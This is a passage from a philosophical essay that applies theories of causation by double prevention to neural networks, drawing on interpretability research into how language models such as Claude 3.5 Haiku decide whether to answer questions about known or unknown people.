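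This also weakens the comparison between the default-on network and Schaffer's gun. The two share a pattern of dependence, but the sear pushes on the spring until the trigger moves, whereas S never fires. Skow raises the same objection to Schaffer's own neuron diagram of the gun, in which the neuron for the raised sear sends no inhibitory signal to the spring. On Skow's view, someone can accept that triggers cause shots without accepting that P causes O.

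In a transformer, a suppressor can act before another component cancels its effect. Suppose S adds −2 to the residual stream in an early layer, P adds 2 in a later one, and O reads the total after that. When P acts, S has already changed the residual stream, but it has not yet kept O from becoming active, because the network has not yet computed O. This is still a case of blocking, like the judge's telegram, which stopped a warning that was already on its way.

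### A suppressor that acts over several tokens

A language model runs its network once for each token it generates, so a suppressor can block an output for several passes before another component inhibits the suppressor. Suppose the default-on network runs four times, with D on in every pass and P on only in the last.

| Pass | D | P | S | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
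| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This looks much more like the gun. S suppresses O for three passes and then stops when P comes on.

But the sear holds back the same spring for the whole hour. In the network, D's signal in the third pass had no effect, and a new signal activates O in the fourth. S may therefore be unlike the sear, because it never held back the signal that activates O.

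S's activity is also new in each pass, but this isn't a problem. Skow counts turning away a laser that is holding a breaking trapdoor in place as interrupting, even though the laser's light is new at every moment. The trapdoor itself persists, however, so the relevant question is whether anything comparable persists on the driver's side.

In a transformer, S might be keeping a single lasting signal from having its effect. The model stores intermediate values for earlier positions in the text, and attention heads read them again in later passes. If the model computed the driver's signal once, while processing the prompt, and each pass reads that stored value, it is reasonable to say that P interrupts S. If each pass computes the signal afresh, blocking is the better description. Skow gives no test for when activity at different times belongs to one process, so his account does not settle cases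 between these two.

Setting P to 0 in the fourth pass turns O off whether or not S was active earlier, so this ablation cannot reveal the difference. To apply Skow's distinction, a researcher would have to record S over the preceding tokens and find out where the driver's signal came from.

### Production that runs through absences

Another way to avoid Hall's division is to define production so that double preventers can be producers. Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, hold that dependence is sufficient for causation and production is necessary. These claims contradict each other on Hall's definition of production, because O depends on P but P does not produce O. Beckers and Vennekens avoid the contradiction by letting absences be links in a chain of production.

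On their definition, one fact directly produces another if it belongs to a set of facts that all hold by the time the effect does, are together sufficient for the effect according to its equation, and would not be sufficient without that one fact. A fact produces an effect if a chain of such steps connects them. With all three inputs on, P's activity is sufficient for S's silence. S's silence and D's activity are together sufficient for O's activity, but D's activity alone is not. P therefore produces O in two steps. Hall's definition breaks this chain at S's silence.

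Beckers and Vennekens prove that an effect depends on a fact if and only if the fact produces the effect and the fact's absence would have produced the effect's absence. So anything an effect depends on also produces it. But they don't think every producer is a cause. If an engineer switches a train to the left-hand track and the two tracks later rejoin, switching the train helps produce its arrival, but not switching it would have produced the arrival too. They conclude that C causes E if and only if C produces E and C's absence would not also have produced E.

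Beckers and Vennekens do not discuss the networks used here, but their definition gives these results for them.

| Case | Produces O? | Would its absence have produced O? | Cause of O? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, with all inputs on | Yes | No | Yes |
| x in the short circuit | Yes | Yes, through T's silence | No |
| P with the backup Q | Yes | Yes, through Q | No |
| D with the second driver B | Yes | Yes, through B | No |
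| P, with T off | Yes | No | Yes |

The definition handles the short circuit well. It counts P, but not x, as a cause, even when T is a separate unit. In that case, Hitchcock's active-route account and Halpern's 2015 definition both count x as a cause.

The result for the second driver is much less plausible. All of O's activation comes from D, but D does not count as a cause because B would have replaced it. Beckers and Vennekens face the same problem when Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't. They answer that Billy might have missed, so a realistic model leaves it open whether the bottle would have shattered without Suzy, and her throw then counts as a cause. But B can't fail in this way, because its equation guarantees that it comes on when D is off. A researcher could treat B's failure as a possibility, because someone could ablate B, but then whether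 D counts as a cause depends on which experiments the researcher has in mind.

The last row is odd too, since O doesn't depend on P when T is off. Beckers and Vennekens accept a similar result. In their example, an assassin decides not to poison some coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it. They say that whichever happened first caused the drinker's survival, and that both are causes if nobody can tell which came first. In the small network, T and P take their values at the same time, so P's activity and T's silence both count as causes of O. In a larger network, P would be a cause if its layer came before T's but not if it came after. It is hard to see why the order of the layers should matter when there was no threat to remove.

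On this view, P causes O in the standard case. Unlike Hall's verdict on production, this verdict doesn't depend on whether a researcher treats S as a separate component. But D and P both count as producers, so "production" no longer marks the difference Hall introduced the term to describe.

### What people say about double prevention

Hall, Skow and Woodward all appeal to what people would say about particular cases, and psychologists have tested such judgments. *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) describes two earlier experiments that seem to conflict. In Walsh and Sloman's experiment, participants read about a person who removed a barrier that a second person was also trying to remove, after which a coin landed heads. Most did not count the person who removed the barrier as a cause of the coin landing heads. Chang asked about a person who removed a barrier in front of a train,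 which then knocked over a house of cards. His participants gave that person an average causal rating of more than 6 out of 7.

Lombrozo ran two sets of experiments on events involving people, artefacts and biological traits. She varied whether participants thought about the events in terms of goals and functions or in terms of mechanisms. When they thought about goals and functions, their causal judgments followed dependence and were relatively insensitive to physical connections. When they thought about mechanisms, both dependence and physical connections mattered. This fits Hitchcock's remark, reported by Woodward, that people more readily accept double prevention as causation when somebody designed it or natural selection favoured it. The trigger and lactose cases both meet that description, which offers an explanation of them that doesn't rely on interrupting.

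In the first experiment of *For Want of a Nail* (Wolff, Barbey and Hausknecht, 2010), 30 students watched animations of cars pushing and pulling one another and chose the best description from a list. In three of the animations, car B held car C back from a line, car A then moved B out of the way, and C crossed the line. All three show interrupting in Skow's sense.

| Animation | "A caused C to cross" | "A allowed C to cross" |
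|---|---|---|
| A pulls B away; B and C equally strong | 10% | 73% |
| A pushes B away; B and C equally strong | 27% | 70% |
| A pushes B away; B stronger than C | 43% | 47% |

When A hit B and B knocked C over the line, 90% chose "caused". Wolff and colleagues explain the results by the forces involved. If C would have crossed by itself, removing B allows it to cross, and if B's was by far the stronger force, people are more willing to say that A caused the crossing. The results are awkward for Skow, because in two of the three animations a large majority preferred "allowed" to "caused". But the results don't show that the students would have denied that A was a cause, since the students could choose only one description and may have thought that allowing is a way of causing.

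According to Thanawala and Erb's *Revisiting causal pluralism* (2024), earlier research had suggested that people rate a double preventer as highly causal only if it acted intentionally, but rate the person who directly brings about the outcome as highly causal whether or not that person acted intentionally. Their 2023 paper of the same name reported two preregistered experiments, with 400 and 450 participants, on intentions and the order of events. Intention raised the causal ratings of both people. Thanawala and Erb also concluded that participants understood the double preventer's link to the outcome as a process, the reverse of what Hall's division would suggest.

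Quillien, O'Neill and Henne (2025), in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, reanalysed two further experiments from Thanawala and Erb (2024). In the experiments' story, Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would stop the package, Clara unplugs the scanner, and the package arrives. Thanawala and Erb varied the order of the three actions. Participants rated Clara as more of a cause than Anna when Clara acted last, and as less of a cause than Anna when Clara acted earlier.

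Skow's distinction doesn't explain this. The scanner doesn't stop the package in any of the orders, so Clara seems to block it every time. If so, the participants who preferred Clara were treating blocking as causation. This matters for Skow because his argument assumes that people's judgments about double prevention are mostly correct.

Quillien and colleagues explain the effect of order with a model in which people imagine many alternatives to what happened and judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across them. Their equations for the story are those of the small network, with Anna as D, Brad as T, Clara as P and the scanner stopping the package as S. If the three inputs are independent and are on with probabilities d, t and p, then:

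- turning P on raises the probability of O by d × t
- turning D on raises the probability of O by 1 − t(1 − p)

The effect of P approaches zero as the threat becomes less likely. If all three probabilities are 0.5, the correlation with O is 0.77 for D and 0.26 for P. These correlations match the usual preference for the driver without relying on any concept of production. In the default-on version, where t is 1, both correlations are 0.58.

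To explain the effect of order, Quillien and colleagues propose that people more readily imagine changes to recent events. If P acted last, people would often imagine it off but nearly always imagine D and T as they were. With d and t at 0.95 and p at 0.5, the correlation is 0.90 for P and 0.23 for D. Fitting the model to the data, the researchers estimated that people left the first event unchanged 92% of the time, the second 71% and the third 17%, and otherwise drew a new value, which could match the original.

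The model's predictions correlated with participants' average ratings at 0.88, but there were only eight averages, and the model had six adjustable probabilities plus the settings that converted its output into ratings. A simpler model, in which people are just biased towards calling recent events causes, reached 0.81. The full model did better in a comparison that penalises complexity, but by only about 1.5 standard errors. The data show that a purely counterfactual theory can account for these judgments, but not that people actually make them in this way.

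Experiments like these bear directly on Woodward's claim, which is about how people judge, and also on Hall's view that ordinary thought contains two concepts of causation. They have less force against Dowe, who is not trying to describe the ordinary concept. The effect of intention shows why judgments alone can't settle what causation is. A person who trips a bodyguard on purpose and one who does it by accident remove the same obstacle in the same way. If people rate the first as more of a cause, then either causation depends on what the person intended, or the ratings partly measure something else, such as blame. Since P has no intentions, ratings of human double preventers are a poor guide to whether P is a cause.

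## Whether anything passes from the double preventer to the output

On the connection view, P does not cause O, because nothing passes from P to O. This was easy to accept for the electrical device, in which active units send pulses of charge and silent units send none. But researchers run neural networks on ordinary computers, which must store and use a value even for a silent unit.

### Zeros in a computer

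When S is 0, the computer writes the bits for 0 into memory. It later reads them, multiplies the number by −2 and adds the result to D's contribution, just as it would if S were 1. So electrical signals run from the circuits that handle P to the memory cells that hold S's value, and from those cells to the circuits that compute O.

Dowe allows that events people think of as negative may turn out to be positive, in which case an apparent omission is really ordinary causation. If S's silence is a pattern of charge in a chip, then perhaps P is a physical cause of O.

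But the same reasoning applies to nearly every other number in the computer. T's value goes into the calculation of S alongside P's, so physical processes link T to O as well, although T can only work against O. Even a weight of 0 doesn't break the link, since computers usually process a whole layer as one block and multiply by the zeros too. If such links were enough for causation, almost every activation in one layer would be a cause of almost every activation in the next. The connection view would then count too many things as causes, which is a standard complaint about the dependence view.

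The links also depend on how the network is run. Some programs skip multiplications by zero, and a person could run the small network with pencil and paper. The physical route from P to O would be different each time, but P's role in the network would be the same. Dowe's theory may still be right about the charges in the chip, but it doesn't identify what a researcher means by P's effect on O.

### Restating absences in positive terms

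In *Turning Negative Causation Back to Positive*, Fazekas and Kampis try to defend the connection view without Dowe's quasi-causation. They argue that some claims about absences are shorthand for longer claims about things that are present. For example, physicists say that an electron hole, which is a missing electron in a material, attracts negative charges. The longer claim mentions only the electrons that remain, which repel a negative charge less strongly than the electrons elsewhere do. Similarly, "S is silent" could be shorthand for a description of some memory cells.

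Fazekas and Kampis accept that this doesn't work for every case. "The gardener's nap killed the plant" mentions no absence, but no physical connection links the nap to the plant. For such cases they propose that people arrive at the negative claim by comparing two sequences of events. Suppose John catches a billiard ball on its way to a pocket. Watching the catch isn't enough to tell that it prevented a score, because that requires knowing where the ball would have gone. The claim joins the catch, which belongs to the actual sequence, to the denial of the score, which belongs to the sequence without the catch. They conclude that the claim doesn't describe a genuine causal relation, because its two parts come from different sequences.

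The small network partly fits this description. With P on, P's contribution outweighs T's at S, and D activates O. With P off, T activates S, and S's contribution outweighs D's. Each case can be described using only things that are present, and "P causes O by silencing S" summarizes the difference between them. But unlike the catch and the score, P's activity and O's activity occur in the same run. The argument therefore applies to each half of the route, from P to S's silence and from S's silence to O, but concluding that P doesn't cause O requires a further step.

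A dependence theorist can also accept the whole account of how people arrive at these claims. Lewis and Woodward test for causation by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened, and researchers make the same comparison when they patch an activation. Fazekas and Kampis suggest that the connection view is nevertheless more fundamental, because contrastive claims follow from claims about connections but not the other way round. They admit that they need a persuasive argument that claims about connections don't follow from contrastive claims, but they don't provide one.

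Their answer to the problem of too many causes is also less attractive for networks. They say that people form negative claims only from sequences they know about, so the Queen's failure to water a plant isn't normally considered a possible cause of its death. By this standard, a network's negative causes would depend on which runs a researcher happened to compare. That is a reasonable account of what the researcher can say, but P had the same effect on O before anyone compared the runs.

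### Following a change as a mark

A computation has no physical conserved quantity that could serve as the connection if the hardware doesn't provide one. If a hundred units take D as an input, each receives D's full value and D loses nothing. When the total at S is −1, the ReLU replaces it with 0.

Salmon's earlier idea, that a causal process can transmit a mark, doesn't require a conserved quantity. A researcher can mark an activation by changing it, then check whether the change shows up in later activations. The table starts from the run in which D, T and P are all 1.

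| Change | S | O |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| D raised to 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| P raised to 1.1 | 0 | 1 |
| P lowered to 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| P lowered to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A small change in D reaches O, while a small change in P disappears at S. This is just the kind of difference that the connection view needs. (Gradient-based methods measure the effect of very small changes, so they give P a score of 0.)

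A large change in P does reach O through S. But S has to become active to carry it, so the change travels along a process that did not occur in the original run. Radioactive tracers are useful because they barely disturb what they trace, whereas lowering P to 0.4 undoes the prevention. If large changes count as marks, P passes the mark test only because O would have been different, and the test becomes one of dependence. Froeyman thinks the same is true of Salmon's 1984 theory in general.

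Counting only small changes avoids this, but it requires a cutoff for what counts as small. If P were 0.51, lowering it by 0.02 would affect O. The result also depends on the ReLU. Many language models use a smoother function called GELU, which multiplies the total x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass* that GELU falls to a minimum near x = −0.75 before rising. If S used GELU, a total of −1 would give it an activation of about −0.16, which the weight of −2 would turn into +0.32 at O. Raising P to 1.1 would reduce this contribution to 0.28, so a small increase in P would lower O, the opposite of the effect a double preventer should have.

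Such negative values can matter in trained models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron whose behaviour in some contexts depends on the negative values of Swish, a function with a similar shape.

Marks also fade in a transformer, so transmission there is a matter of degree. Oskin edited a small model so that a component wrote a chosen direction into the residual stream, then measured how much of that direction was left at the end. Directions written before the second layer kept about a tenth of their strength, and those written in the last third of the model up to eight tenths. Salmon's definition requires a mark to persist without further interventions, but every layer of a transformer adds something to the stream.

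### A conserved score

Another substitute comes from a method that has a conservation rule built into it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to show which pixels of an image led a classifier to its answer. Their method takes the output's value as an amount of "relevance" and hands it back, layer by layer, to the input. In the basic rule, a unit k with relevance R_k divides it among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

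share of unit i = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ik is the weight from i to k, and the sum is over all units that feed k. The shares add up to R_k, so the total is the same at every layer. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) calls this a conservation law, and *RUDDER* (2018) compares it to Kirchhoff's law for electric charge.

When all three inputs of the small network are 1, O has a relevance of 1. D contributes 1 to O and S contributes 0, so D receives all of O's relevance. S has none to pass back to T and P, so they receive 0. These scores match the connection view exactly.

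But the agreement depends heavily on the choice of rule and of run. Suppose D and T are 3 and P is 1, so that P silences S only partly. S is 3 − 2 = 1, and O is also 3 − 2 = 1. At O, D contributes 3 and S contributes −2, and these are the scores they receive. At S, T contributes 3 and P contributes −2, so T receives −2 × 3 = −6 and P receives −2 × −2 = 4. The scores of the three inputs add up to 1, as they should, but P now has a higher score than D.

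*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a family of alternative rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. The positive contributions share α times the relevance, and the negative ones share −β times it. The analyst can choose any α and β with β ≥ 0 and α − β = 1. On the same run, two common choices give the following scores.

| Rule | D | T | P | Total |
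|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −6 | 4 | 1 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

All three rules conserve relevance, but they give P scores of 4, 0 and 1. Nothing in the network determines which is correct. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends choosing among rules by the quality of their heatmaps, which is sensible if the aim is a useful picture. Bach and colleagues say that conservation doesn't fix a unique set of scores or guarantee that the scores are meaningful. Their example is a rule that conserves the total but scores every input as favouring a positive prediction, even inputs that counted against it.

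Relevance can't substitute for charge as a conserved quantity that passes from the double preventer (D) to the output (O). Conservation of charge limits what a circuit can do, and experiments could have shown it to be false. Total relevance is conserved because the denominator in the propagation rule ensures it, as *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) notes. Relevance is also assigned backwards, from the output to the inputs, after the network has finished computing, so it doesn't pass from D to O.

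A score of 0 doesn't even show that P did little. With D and T at 3, the basic rule gives P a score of 4 when P is 1 and almost 6 when P is 1.49. At 1.51, P silences S completely, and P's score drops to 0. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring* (2018) discusses the related problem that units with an activation of 0 pass no relevance back. Two earlier remedies broke the conservation rule, so the paper proposes a third that adjusts the scores to keep the total the same.

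### Silencing and cancelling

In most of the examples so far, P keeps S inactive. In a residual stream, P can instead cancel what S wrote, as when S adds −2 and P later adds 2. If D adds 1, O receives the total of 1.

| | P silences S | P cancels S |
|---|---|---|
| P's own contribution to O | 0 | 2 |
| O if P's activation rises by 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| O if P's value is set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation gives the same result whether P silences S or cancels it, so a dependence theorist can treat the two cases alike. On the connection view they are quite different, because when P cancels S, P's contribution is part of the sum that O receives, and small changes in that contribution reach O. Mumford and Anjum could say that P exercises a power towards O's activity, just as D does. A theorist who denies that P causes O when P silences S should therefore accept that P causes O when P cancels S.

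However, the stream stores only the running total. After P has added its 2, the stream is exactly as it would have been if neither S nor P had written anything. The contributions of −2 and 2 both reach O in the sense that they are terms in a sum, but O can't respond to either of them separately.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues found cancelling of this kind in a four-layer language model (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, 2023). They measured how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream at later points. The output of one attention head in the earliest layer stayed almost intact for two layers and then nearly vanished. Six of the eight heads in the next layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of that output.

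To check that the erasing heads were responding to the earlier head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the earlier head's output from what the erasing heads read, but left it in the residual stream. About 91% of the output then survived that layer's attention block, compared with 12% normally. So the erasing heads read the earlier head's output and write a negative copy of it.

The researchers also show how this can mislead someone who looks only at what reaches the output. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the model's final weights to measure which next tokens it favours, ignoring what later components do. By this measure, the early head strongly favoured "bottom" over "top" as the end of a sentence about where something was in a cupboard. But the score hardly changed when the researchers gave the head unrelated text as its input, so it depended little on the sentence.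 Across a sample of texts, the erasing heads removed an average of about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

Erasing is double prevention only when the erased vector would have lowered the output in question. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, and they think the erasing heads mainly free up space in the residual stream. But suppressors in larger models can also work by subtraction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes copy-suppression heads, which detect that the model is confidently predicting a token from earlier in the text and lower that prediction. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* reports neurons, mostly in the last few layers, that reduce the same direction they detect.

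Cancelling seems to be very common. In the eighteen models that Oskin examined, the contributions that pushed against the predicted token were typically about seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. A single prediction rests on thousands of components if an analyst adds up the sizes of all contributions regardless of sign, but on only a few dozen if the analyst divides by the net instead. Oskin prefers the net and treats most of the opposing contributions as traffic that the architecture needs anyway. That may be right, but it is another decision about accounting, and the number of components listed as contributing to an output depends on how the analyst treats contributions that cancel.

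### What counts as absence

Both sides in the dispute talk about P or S being absent, but in a network someone has to choose a baseline value to represent absence, such as zero, an average or the value from another input.

The choice can reverse the result. Suppose that D and T are 1 on every input and P is 1 on half of them. S is then 1 on the other half, so P and S both average 0.5. The table shows what happens to O when a researcher replaces one value at a time on a run where P is 1. In the last column, the replacement comes from a randomly chosen input, and the figure is O's average over many such replacements.

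| Value replaced | O with zero | O with the average | O with values from other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Setting S to 0 changes nothing, since S is already 0, but setting it to its average, 0.5, subtracts 1 from O and turns O off. Setting P to 0 lets S switch on, but setting it to its average, also 0.5, is just enough to keep S silent. So P appears to be a cause of O when the baseline is zero but not when it is the average, and the reverse is true of S's silence. D also doesn't appear to be a cause when the baseline is the average, because D is always on and its average is its actual value.

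*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting an attention head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a particular input. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation. In the small network, however, no input gives P or S its average value of 0.5, so using the average puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

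The choice of baseline also changes results in trained models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the band of inputs used to find them. When the replacement values came from other inputs, the circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on that band in every model. When the replacement values were averages, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zeros it vanished and even reversed in two of them. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the replacement values and not from real specialisation.

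The dependence view can accommodate both results. O depends on whether P is 1 or 0, but not on whether P is 1 or 0.5, so the two experiments test different claims and both results are correct. P is a cause on Woodward's definition because some intervention on it changes O, though an experiment that uses only the average does not include that intervention. Lewis could add that P is weaker at 0.5, not absent. However, "O depends on P" is then incomplete until someone specifies the alternative value of P.

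The connection view has a harder time, because "S sends nothing to O" treats 0 as nothing. Suppose an engineer rewrites the network so that S's value is always 0.5 lower than before and adjusts O to compensate:

S = max(0, T − 2P) − 0.5

O = max(0, D − 2S − 1)

This network gives the same output as the original for every input. But when P silences S, S has the value −0.5 and contributes +1 to O, as much as D does, and a constant of −1 cancels S's contribution. A process theorist could insist that this is a different network with different causes. But it is odd for P's status as a cause to depend on which activity level the engineer labels 0. Hall's test for production has the same weakness, since applying its premise that no other events occur means assuming that nothing happens in a unit at 0.

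The test with small changes works better, because it gives the same result in the rewritten network. A small change in D alters O, but a small change in P doesn't, because the ReLU at S blocks it wherever the zero is. This may be the best way to distinguish D from P in these networks without appealing to physics. But the difference is in how O depends on the two units, and a dependence theorist can describe it without supposing that anything passes between units.

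## A language model that answers when it recognises a name

In the small network, D drives the output and P only keeps the suppressor silent. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar arrangement in a trained language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied what happens inside the model when somebody asks it about a familiar or an unfamiliar person.

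### Declining by default

Researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin, a fictitious person, plays, and told it to answer in one word. The model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the formatting that marks a text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, it continued with "Pickleball". A network trained to continue text will tend to guess here, because such sentences usually end with a sport. Further training, called fine-tuning, teaches it to decline when it is acting as an assistant.

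The model answers "Basketball" when asked the same question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues identified several groups of features by comparing the two questions, and gave the groups rough labels.

| Features | What activates them | What they do | Counterpart in the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Any conversation with a user | Activate "can't answer" | T |
| Unknown name | Any name, by default | Activate "can't answer" | T |
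| Can't answer | The two groups above | Promote an apology | S |
| Known answer | Questions about familiar people and things | Suppress "can't answer" and "unknown name" | P |
| Sport | The word "sport" | Promote names of sports | D |
| Michael Jordan | His name | Promote "Basketball", activate "known answer", suppress "can't answer" | D and P |

The Assistant features are always active during a conversation, so the "can't answer" features then behave like the suppressor in the default-on network. The pickleball answer resembles the case where T and P are both 0 and O is on because nothing activates S. This is only a resemblance, because removing the formatting also changes much else in the model.

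The "can't answer" features also differ from S in how they block an answer. S subtracts from O, while these features promote a rival output, the "I" that begins an apology. A language model turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the only candidates are an answer with score a and an apology with score r, then

probability of the answer = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eʳ)

When a is 4 and r is 0, the answer has a probability of 98%. Raising r to 8 lowers that probability to 2% without changing a. So the "known answer" features could make a large difference to the probability of "Basketball" and none to its score, and whether the answer depends on those features may vary with which of the two a researcher measures.

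### What the interventions changed

Lindsey and colleagues then changed each group of features in the model itself and recorded its next-token probabilities. The strengths in the table are multiples of a group's ordinary activation, and a negative multiple pushes the model in the opposite direction.

| Person | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known answer at +5 | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, apology 9% |
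| Batkin | Unknown name at −20 | Chess 88%, apology 1% |
| Batkin | Can't answer at −10 | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known answer at −20 | 91% on words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Can't answer at +20 | Apology 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | Unknown name at +20 | Basketball 99% |

Most of these results are what we would expect from the small network. Raising the double preventer or lowering the suppressor makes the model answer, and doing the reverse stops it from answering. The exception is the last row, where Lindsey and colleagues could not get the model to decline to answer about Jordan by raising the "unknown name" features, even at strengths that began to break the model. The "known answer" features stayed at about their usual level during this test, so they may have kept suppressing "can't answer", but nobody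 has shown that this is the reason.

A bigger problem is that Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features in these tests by multiplying them by negative numbers instead of zero. In the small network this wouldn't matter, because O is off whether P is 0 or −20. In a language model, a value of −20 may have effects that a value of 0 would not. The Jordan test therefore shows that the answer depends on the "known answer" features having their usual value rather than a large negative one, but not what would happen if they were inactive. Even on the Batkin question, they were at 28% of their level for Jordan.

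Lindsey and colleagues say that the strengths they needed were high compared with the features' usual activations, and conclude that they have found "only a part of the story". They also warn that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. They base their account of this circuit on questions about four people.

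### Similar features in smaller models

Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had reported related features in three smaller open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs and asked the models for facts about each one. They classed an item as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

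To find features, they used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. They gave each feature a score:

score = share of known items that activate it − share of unknown items that activate it

Features for unknown items are scored the opposite way. The features were then ranked by their lowest score across the four types of item, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. The best ones were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

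Ferrando and colleagues tested these features on 100 questions about unknown items of each type. Adding the "unknown" feature to Gemma 2 2B's residual stream made the model decline almost every question. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

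Unlike the Haiku tests, the altered weights remove a feature's contribution instead of reversing it. But the feature they remove is the "unknown" one, on the suppressor's side, so they show that declining depends on that feature, not that answering depends on the "known" one. Ferrando and colleagues also don't report that the "known" feature suppresses the "unknown" one. The evidence for double prevention, as opposed to two features with opposite effects, therefore comes mainly from Haiku.

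The two papers tested unfamiliarity features under different conditions, so their results may not conflict. Raising these features made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, but the 100 questions were about unknown items, for which the "known" feature should have been mostly inactive. Raising them had no such effect on Haiku's answer about Jordan, a famous name. Ferrando and colleagues do show Gemma declining to answer about a well-known basketball player, but they give only one example.

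Ferrando and colleagues mostly used existing autoencoders for models that had not been fine-tuned as assistants, yet the features affected refusals in the fine-tuned versions. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning reused features the model already had. If so, training connected recognition to answering because the connection was useful, much as natural selection favoured the combination of parts in Woodward's lactose example.

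### Releasing an answer and supplying its content

The Haiku results support two separate claims:

1. The "known answer" features release an answer by suppressing the tendency to decline.
2. Other features determine what the answer will be.

Three different interventions that removed the block on answering the Batkin question produced the same leading guess, chess. The guess probably didn't come from the "known answer" features, because one of the interventions, suppressing the "can't answer" features, left them almost unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues found that the word "sport" activates a general pathway for naming sports. For Jordan, another pathway runs from his name to basketball specifically.

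But Batkin doesn't exist, so the "known answer" features had no correct answer to carry. A better test would use real people whose sport the model can name in some settings but declines to name in others. If raising the features produced the right sport for each person, the same change would have produced different answers, so the content must already have been in the model.

Lindsey and colleagues used a different question to test more directly what determines the content of a model's answer. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced its features for Texas with features for California. The model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A similar swap between two athletes, with the "known answer" features held fixed, would show whether the athlete's own features determine which sport the model names.

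### How false answers arise

If one set of features releases an answer and another supplies its content, the first can release an answer when the content is missing. Strengthening the "known answer" features caused this artificially for Batkin, and Lindsey and colleagues obtained a more elaborate case with their co-author Josh Batson. When asked to name a paper by him, the model normally apologises. With the "known answer" features at 5 times their usual strength, it described him as a researcher but still declined to name a paper. At 15 times, it credited him with a work called "The Batson Principle", on ethical decision-making in business.

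The model made a similar mistake without any intervention when Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer. They think the model recognised Karpathy's name, which activated the "known answer" features even though the model lacked the information to answer the question.

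The wording of that refusal supports the distinction between releasing an answer and supplying its content. The model declined to name a paper but still described Karpathy as the author of influential papers on deep learning. So suppressing the features removed the answer without removing the model's stored information about him.

The claim that the model lacked the answer is less secure. In another published response, it gives the ImageNet paper first and then "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. The model could evidently produce a correct title, so the mistake may be partly a failure to select the right paper, not just a release without knowledge.

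The familiarity of Karpathy's name also matters, because a false answer about an unfamiliar name needs a different explanation, such as a suppressor that is too weak. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the unmodified Gemma model said that a player named Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. Adding a moderate amount of the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer, but adding more made it describe him as a professional soccer player. Increasing the feature evidently does not always make the model more cautious.

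False answers about familiar subjects seem harder to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) fine-tuned models to decline where they had previously given false answers, and distinguished two types of false answer. In the first type, the models' internal states are similar across cases, and training on some cases taught the models to decline in new ones. In the second, the internal states vary with the subject. Models trained on the first type declined in only 28% of cases of the second, and training directly on the second type raised this only to 33%. If recognising a subject helps release these answers, a general lesson about unfamiliar names would do little to prevent them.

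### Another route through attention

The separation of release from content is less clear in the Gemma models. There, Ferrando and colleagues found attention heads that copy facts about a person or thing from its name to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to the name, even when the name was known, and adding the "known" feature increased it.

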